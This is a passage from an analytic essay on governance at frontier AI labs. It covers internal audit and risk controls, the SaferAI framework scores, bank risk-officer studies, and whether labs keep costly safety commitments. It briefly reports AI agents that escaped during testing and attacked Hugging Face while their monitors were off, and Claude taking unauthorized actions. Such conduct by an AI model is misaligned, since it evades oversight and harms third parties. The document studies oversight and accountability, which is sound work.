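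A company can soften the trade-off by giving guardians narrower powers that are hard to take away. The legal scholar Patrick Corrigan, whose proposals van den Hoek discusses, would let guardians veto only a limited set of major decisions. A committee that can delay a model but can't dismiss the chief executive or speak for the company on foreign policy has fewer ways to cause a crisis. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is close to this. But whoever writes the list of decisions has to guess where the danger will come from. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, for example, escaped during testing, before there was a release to veto.

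## What controls inside a lab would catch a risk, and which exist?

Directors and trustees can act on a dangerous test result only if they hear about it, and the first person to see it is usually a researcher far below them. Banks have long had a similar problem with risky trades and loans. Most now use a standard system of internal checks, which AI labs have only partly copied.

### The three lines model

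The three lines model splits responsibility for a risk among three groups. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, and they have to manage it. At a bank they include traders and loan officers, and at an AI lab they are the researchers and product managers who build and release models. The second line advises these people and challenges their decisions. It usually consists of a chief risk officer, who oversees risks across the company, and the legal and compliance teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly. Internal auditors report to the board of directors instead of the executives whose work they check.

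*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) argues that part-time directors need such an ally because they otherwise depend on what the executives tell them. The three lines model also helps to find risks that nobody is managing. For example, a lab's safety and security teams might each assume that the other is watching for stolen model weights.

The model became popular after the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent said their company used it, as did 96 percent of those at financial institutions. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the whole model reduces risk. There is weak evidence that internal audit alone does. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but a manager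 who has just been through an audit may simply feel safer.

### One test result under deadline

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in ten days. A researcher tests whether it can help someone make a toxin, and in 6 of 40 attempts it solves a step that earlier models always got wrong. Under the lab's policy, a model that gives "meaningful" help needs stronger safeguards, which would take two months to build.

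Her team lead sees the result first, and he has ten days. Schuett points out in his paper on internal audit that the people who evaluate a model often developed it too, and may play down a worrying result without realizing it. The lead has several defensible choices. He could combine her test with nine others that the model passed, which would turn 6 successes in 40 attempts (15 percent) into 6 in 400 (1.5 percent). He could also ask her to repeat the test with a simpler prompt, or decide that one step of a recipe isn't "meaningful" help.

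The chief risk officer then gets a two-page summary that gives the figure as 1.5 percent. He may not notice that he sees only what the team chose to show him. If he asks for the raw data, he may not know enough biology to question it. He may also report to the executive who set the release date, or assume that the team would have reported any problem.

Internal auditors probably won't see the result before the release, because they review a sample of the company's work on a schedule. They are more likely to have discovered months earlier that team leads were reporting averages that hid bad results. The board could then have ordered the evaluators to send their raw scores directly to the risk officer.

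The researcher could also go to the auditors herself. Schuett suggests making internal audit a contact point for whistleblowers because it is independent of management but still inside the company. The researcher could describe a hazardous result in detail without leaking it, and the auditors could take it to the board the same day.

A second route to the board could make an accurate report much more likely. If the result has to pass through four people, and each has an 80 percent chance of conveying how serious it is, the board gets an accurate account only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If going to the auditors works in half of the cases where the usual route fails, the figure rises to 70 percent. But the auditors need to be free of the deadline that distorted the first report.

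### Designing an internal audit function

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three areas an internal audit team could examine. The first is the models, including whether the tests for dangerous abilities are valid and whether the filters work. The second is the systems around the models, such as access controls, activity logs and monitoring. The third is governance, meaning whether the right people make the decisions and have the information they need.

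Auditing the models gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it is expensive and the findings go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but a company can have good procedures and still fail technically. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and a policy for handling incidents, yet it left a known software flaw unpatched and suffered a major data breach in 2017.

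OpenAI's failure in the summer of 2026 is a good argument for auditing systems. An auditor comparing a list of evaluations with a list of active monitors might have noticed that the monitors were off for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The auditor would not have needed to understand the agents to notice this.

An audit limited to tests before release would also miss abilities that users add later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such additions, including more computing time per question, account for a growing share of AI progress. Somebody therefore has to check that the company keeps monitoring the model after release.

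#### Staff and independence

A lab could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors would know the company well and could see secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders might doubt their independence. Auditors drawn from the safety team might also end up checking controls they had designed. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the lab consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of audit inside the lab who can bring in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

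A lab will have trouble finding people who understand both auditing and advanced AI. Executives also tend to find informal ways to influence auditors, even those who formally report to the board. Who sits on the board matters too. At OpenAI, auditors could report to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic to both the directors and the trustees.

#### Access and timing

Policies and organization charts describe what a company intends to do, but interviews and incident records are better evidence of what its staff actually do. To test a model or its security, auditors also need technical material such as logs and sometimes the model's weights, which would do the most damage if they leaked. In the toxin example, an auditor who saw only the policy would correctly report that the lab had a testing procedure, but would need the researcher's logs to find the original 15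 percent.

Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine the most sensitive material in a secure room, for a limited time and under supervision. If the lab still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

High-risk parts of a company usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between audits. The threats change quickly too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model, and by November it was reporting a campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. An unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow for a release in ten days. Software could check logs and monitors continuously, but someone would have to audit that software too.

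Audits can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months to that time. He argues that such delays can benefit the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that loss fell on Alphabet's shareholders rather than outsiders.

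A European code of practice, which many leading AI developers have signed, may push labs toward internal audit. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks and for reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. Internal audit would satisfy this requirement, but companies can choose another arrangement.

### What twelve companies have promised

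*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of labs' internal controls. The researchers, at the research organization SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment, and governance.

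A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. It got 0 if its framework didn't mention the subject, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 for an exemplary one. A promise that the company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may" do so. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

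The median company scored 18 percent overall and 20 percent on risk governance. Anthropic had the highest governance score, at 49 percent, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 38 and OpenAI at 35. Google DeepMind scored 12 percent and Cohere came last with 7.

| Control | Highest score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding on a release | 75% (six companies) | 2 of 12 |
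| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 of 12 |
| Risk committee of executives | 90% (G42) | 10 of 12 |
| Central team coordinating all AI risks | 50% (NVIDIA) | 10 of 12 |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 9 of 12 |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | 9 of 12 |

Most companies have written down how they will decide whether to release a model, but far fewer have promised independent checks on the information behind that decision. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they assessed had an established central risk function, and that seven, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit.

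Even the companies with high scores have combined or weakened some of the roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its safety policy but also approves training and release decisions, so the same person may have to both make a decision and challenge it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90 percent as an advisory committee, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. Microsoft says its framework is subject to independent internal audit, though it is unclear whether the auditors assess the risks or only check that staff followed the procedure.

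A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 75 percent on risk governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because labs can borrow governance practices from older industries, while many methods for measuring AI risks don't exist yet. This seems right, and it makes the low governance scores harder to excuse, because a lab can hire an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough.

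The scores, however, measure published policies rather than practice. A company may have good controls that it says little about, or publish an impressive framework and ignore it. According to Schuett, the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit teams in 2022, though those teams often neglected AI's risks to society. The zeros for Meta and Amazon therefore mean only that their safety frameworks gave auditors no role.

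SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The rankings depend heavily on what an assessor counts. Meta scored 21 percent here and Google DeepMind 20, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

### Evidence from banks

Banks provide better evidence on whether strong risk officers make a difference, because many of them went through the same crisis at the same time. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) covers 72 listed American bank holding companies that held 78 percent of the banking system's assets.

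An index measured how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combined the six parts into one number based on how they varied together.

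The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between banks, went with about 11 percent less tail risk during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5 and 13 percent. The average fall on a bad day was 4.7 percent, so a stronger risk function would have reduced it to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent, a useful but modest improvement.

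Only 40 percent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so simply having one no longer set a bank apart. The officer's standing varied much more, and so did the quality of the board's oversight, which seemed to account for most of the lower tail risk during the financial crisis. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied up to 372 American banks and found that those whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis.

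#### Did the risk officers cause the difference?

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer may have done little to reduce the bank's risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of lasting differences in how cautious banks are. Those with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk controls in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

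To deal with this problem, they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture. They also estimated each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since a change in one bank's attitude to risk could hardly explain what its peers did. The link with lower tail risk held in both tests, but they accept that cause and effect are very hard to separate. Banks of similar size may, for example, have faced the same pressure from regulators, which could have reduced their risks directly.

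Another result is a reason for more caution. If strong risk officers protected their banks, those banks should have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis. An initial comparison suggested they did, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of these securities.

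A senior risk officer can also fail. Nicodemus (2020) reported that Credit Suisse had merged its heads of risk and compliance into one board-level position. According to finews.asia's *Large Gaps in Swiss Risk Management Practice*, the bank did this partly to eliminate duplication. The officer in that post left in April 2021, after the bank lost an estimated $4.7 billion in the collapse of the investment fund Archegos. This doesn't prove the merger caused the loss, but some duplication in checks is useful because one person may notice what another missed.

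### Controls for a risk with no loss history

A bank's risk officer can support an objection with decades of data on unpaid loans, but a lab's risk officer has no such data on catastrophes. The lab may therefore have to weigh the officer's judgment against the engineers', so the officer's rank and technical knowledge may matter even more than at a bank.

Banks and labs differ less than this contrast suggests. Ellul and Yerramilli discuss one explanation for the 2008 crisis, which is that bank managers relied on past losses and neglected events that seemed very unlikely. Past losses were a poor guide, but banks with stronger risk functions still did somewhat better. This is encouraging for labs, although those banks at least knew how to recognize a bad loan.

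A bigger difficulty is that an AI lab's failures can harm people who own no shares in it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk through banks' share prices, so their results mostly show that risk officers can protect shareholders. A lab's risk officer may have to delay a profitable model to protect everyone else. Even bank shareholders didn't consistently value strong controls, since banks with a higher index had better share returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years. AI labs haven't yet been through a comparable crisis, so their investors may see a powerful risk officer mainly as an expense.

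Some controls work without a record of past losses. A lab can check whether its monitors are running, whether evaluators' raw results reach the risk officer, and whether the board can dismiss that officer without the chief executive's agreement. It could also test its reporting chain by planting fake dangerous results and counting how many reach the board intact. If it planted 20 and all of them arrived intact, the lab could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of such results are lost or altered, assuming that real ones are treated the same way. To make that assumption reasonable, the auditors would have to keep the exercise secret from the evaluation teams and plant some results in the last week before a release.

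## Do labs keep safety commitments that cost them money?

Publishing a safety framework costs a lab little money. Better evidence of how a lab behaves under pressure comes from cases in which it made a commitment in advance, keeping that commitment was expensive, and outsiders could see what it chose. If the lab made no commitment in advance, it can describe any convenient delay as caution.

Keeping an expensive promise is better evidence that a lab is serious about safety than keeping a cheap one, because other labs keep cheap promises too. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab is serious. If serious labs keep a cheap promise 95 percent of the time and other labs keep it 90 percent of the time, a kept promise raises the outsider's estimate to only 51 percent. If serious labs keep an expensive promise 70 percent of the time and other labs keep it 10 percent of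 the time, a kept promise raises the estimate to 88 percent and a broken one lowers it to 25 percent.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways for people to control AI far more capable than themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its existing computing resources to the work and hoped to finish it within four years. The promise was expensive because the team needed the same chips that OpenAI used to train new models and run ChatGPT.

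The team never received the promised 20%, according to people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the company did not immediately respond to questions. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary on daily.dev. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. Fortune reported that Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

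The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The pledge covered the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips, so a team with 1 or 2 percent of the later total may have had more than a tenth of what OpenAI promised. But OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three years of the pledge left and has published no figures. Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because people who knew the team talked to reporters.

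### Shorter safety tests

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers sometimes had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

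Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI had not promised any particular number of days of testing. So the shorter tests are evidence of commercial pressure, but they don't prove that OpenAI broke a commitment. Automation can make a short test as good as a long one if the testers know what to look for, but it helps less with abilities that nobody expected.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

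Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally contained one of the industry's clearest promises that would be expensive to keep. The 2023 version set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy would require the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

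The early record was fairly good. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small lapses, including finishing a set of tests three days late. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons.

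That same month, Anthropic narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in its changelog that these threats didn't justify the protection. That may be correct, but Anthropic was relaxing its own standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic also says it met the third level at a reasonable cost, so this case is little evidence of what it would do if the cost were high.

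On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update. Anthropic would still pursue its own safety plans whatever its rivals did. But the stricter measures needed to keep catastrophic risk low were now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic could not commit to following alone.

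Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the safeguards it would need later might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A report by the research institute RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet achievable and would probably require government help.

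The difficulty of measuring danger only partly explains the change. Anthropic had already added the safeguards in unclear cases, and it could have kept doing so as long as it could afford them. Cost and competition therefore seem to have mattered more. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

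According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word when it withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore never had to choose between pausing and openly breaking the promise. But that was the main situation in which outsiders had reason to rely on the promise, and Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it could cost much money.

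The episode also shows how little protection the policy had against change. Under the new version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no veto. Two months later, Anthropic updated the policy to let the trustees request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. It also promised to brief them regularly, which should make it harder for the company to surprise them.

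Anthropic replaced some of its binding rules with public goals and has met several of those goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, nearly three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside hackers who had earned rewards for finding them. The work is useful, but meeting the goal didn't require Anthropic to hold back a product.

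### Clauses about careless rivals

The new policy promises to delay development in certain circumstances, most of which depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if needed, while the lead lasts |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
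| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and one competitor is careless | No specific promise about rivals | No |

The last situation is probably the most common in a competitive industry. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors at the frontier, and each has a 70 percent chance of showing that its safety measures are strong. If their choices are independent, there is only a 17 percent chance that all five will do so (0.7⁵). Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

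OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards in such a case, so its earlier promise to pause had an exception.

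There is a good argument for making safety promises conditional on what rival labs do. If a lab promises to stop regardless, its rivals can benefit from its caution without being careful themselves, whereas a promise to be careful only if they are gives each of them some reason to improve. This works only if the labs can check on each other and start from a reasonably safe position. If every lab waits for the others to prove that they are safe, they can all keep racing without breaking their policies.

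### The Pentagon dispute

The same week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused the Defense Department's demand to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute led to President Trump's ban on Anthropic's products. Dario Amodei argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough to power those weapons.

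The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. Hours later, OpenAI announced it would supply models for the department's classified networks.

Anthropic's defense contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.6 percent of the revenue it earned in the first nine months of 2026. The ban and the label threatened much more revenue, because companies that sell to the military might have to stop using Claude. Anthropic's management couldn't have known how far the government would go, but still refused to give in.

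This is the clearest case of a lab keeping a commitment at a serious cost. Anthropic had set the limits before the dispute, and its decision was public. The refusal probably also won it some goodwill. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. But a company chasing revenue could have pleased its staff more easily than by fighting the president.

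The case is limited evidence of whether a lab would hold back a dangerous model, because Anthropic refused two uses of a product it continued to sell to everyone else. Holding back the product would have interrupted sales to all its customers and given competitors time to catch up.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work over its Astra model. The pause partly kept a commitment, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had set the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in advance. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. Changing the rules during an emergency may improve them, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the company followed them.

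Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But on September 1 it disclosed that it had paused some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents and had suspended some of the riskier training exercises for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while their teams stopped developing new features.

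Both labs slowed down somewhat, but both had just suffered embarrassing failures. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the changes but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He has a point, because slowing down only after an accident can't prevent the first one.

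### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the protection of its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

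Amodei called the six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also gave up staff time. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from its model-building teams.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, which would be about $105 billion on its listing value. Investors may have seen the delay as a sign that the company had a comfortable lead, or been reacting to something else, such as rumors that weekend of a breakthrough in codebreaking. One morning's trading can't show how they would react to a six-month delay, but it does suggest that executives sometimes overestimate how much caution will hurt their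 share price.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the model's estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. On this estimate, each day of delay in pretraining postpones those capabilities by about an hour and a half.

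Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expected the wait to achieve more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. In his group's model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Anthropic has adopted the rule only as an experiment, so it could drop it just when waiting became expensive.

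These estimates measure only time, but Anthropic's main aims were better security and alignment. If the six-week delay prevents theft of the model's weights, it will have been worth far more than three days. The forecast still shows that a delay can be expensive for a company without slowing the race much.

Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause cost. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That may be true of an outright lie, but employees could honestly disagree about how much work a pause had displaced.

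Anthropic had not publicly promised this delay, which came nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause. Amodei wrote that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard before training its next generation of models, and had found that it did not yet meet that standard. The voluntary pause reflects well on Anthropic's managers, but the public has no assurance that they would pause again.

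### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

If unusual legal structures make labs more careful, labs without them should be less careful. Google DeepMind is one such lab, since it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders sought a more independent legal structure for years, partly because they didn't think a single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied the lab more closely to Google's products.

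Meta is also an ordinary corporation, controlled by its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. Relying on the status is risky because shareholders who agree can usually drop it, unless someone else holds a veto.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison of AI companies. For the July edition, seven outside experts gave nine companies American school grades based on 37 indicators of responsible conduct.

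| Lab | Legal form | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | C (2.01) | C− |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| xAI | Former PBC | F (0.65) | F |

The two labs with mission guardians took the top two places among the five graded. If legal form had nothing to do with the grades, this would still happen one time in ten. OpenAI also leads Google DeepMind by only 0.27 points, while Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69, although neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has guardians. Something other than legal form, such as the views of the people in charge, must explain much of the variation.

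The experts' comments on individual labs are more informative than the averages. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage employees from raising concerns. At xAI, they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. OpenAI and Anthropic have bodies outside management with limited power over such decisions.

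The index has weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The experts saw no evidence from after June 3, so the grades leave out the summer's incidents and Anthropic's delay. Governance is also one of the six areas they graded, so a lab may earn credit for an elaborate structure even if it has no effect.

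The index is harder to dismiss when it reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Only two of the four have mission guardians, and the guardians do not seem to have made much difference when the pledges became inconvenient.

### Do they all follow the market?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different comparison, between the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and what the companies have done. The three structures differ, and OpenAI has changed its own twice, so she can compare across companies and over time. Her report for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, came out on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

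She finds that all three ultimately "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favor of their financial interest. They need so much money to train and run their models that a structure meant to balance profit against the public good cannot withstand the pressure. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), an abstract published earlier that month, adds that stock market listings will weaken the incentive to put the mission first but will also give activists new opportunities as shareholders.

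Her conclusion fits OpenAI's broken promise of computing power and the retreat from pledges to pause. It is too sweeping for the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic could have avoided a federal ban by giving in but refused. Explaining that refusal as good for the company's reputation, and so for its business in the long run, would make her conclusion impossible to disprove, because almost any kept promise can look profitable over a long enough period.

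Labs have turned down particular customers, accepted delays of weeks and moved some of their staff to safety work, but there is no public case of a lab giving up its position among the leading labs to keep a promise. Anthropic removed the promise most likely to require that, and Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Why the evidence is thin

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and most of their expensive choices date from the past three years. The effect of a company's structure is also hard to separate from the effect of the founders who chose it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a more safety-focused company, and people like that might have refused the Pentagon with or without a trust. To separate the two effects, researchers would need similar founders who had chosen different structures, or a lab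 whose founders had left. OpenAI's restructuring helps somewhat, because it changed the company's legal form while Altman stayed in charge, but OpenAI's models, rivals and finances were changing at the same time.

Many decisions also remain secret. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee says it has formally asked for a delay twice, and those requests may be better examples of a structure working than any public case. Guardians can also have an unseen effect if executives drop a risky plan because they expect the guardians to object. But a lab that quietly weakens a test has no reason to announce it, so the public record probably overstates how often labs keep their promises.

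Nobody can observe what each lab would have done under a different structure. Anthropic's management made the company's two most expensive choices in 2026, with no public sign that the trustees had to press for either. Under the business judgment rule, the same managers could legally have made those choices at an ordinary corporation.

Anthropic's next decision may be more informative because this time it has publicly committed in advance to extending the delay if its security and alignment aren't good enough by January. It also now has public shareholders, who may be less patient with a second delay than with the first.

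## What can outsiders do to make a lab's governance hold?

Anthropic's management chose to delay its next model, but a lab's safety need not depend only on its managers. Courts, outside evaluators, employees who report risks and governments can also make it harder for a lab to neglect safety. A lawsuit usually comes after the damage, though, while an evaluator may see a danger during training.

### Suing over the mission

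A mission is hard to enforce if the people who care about it can't sue. The attorneys general can enforce the conditions they set for OpenAI's restructuring, and shareholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. Elon Musk sued as a donor who had given the nonprofit $38 million, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). In his 2024 suit, he claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donations for their stated purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves.

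After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject both of Musk's claims on May 18, 2026. They found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline to sue. The verdict was advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

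The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. They also didn't consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business counted against him.

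Deadlines for filing lawsuits are a serious problem for anyone trying to stop amoral drift, because the changes can happen over years. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, later agreed to more generous terms for investors, and removed the caps on their returns in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step can show little harm, but waiting until the change is obvious may mean missing the deadline. Specific promises, like those in California's memorandum with OpenAI, reduce the problem because it is easier to tell when the company has broken one.

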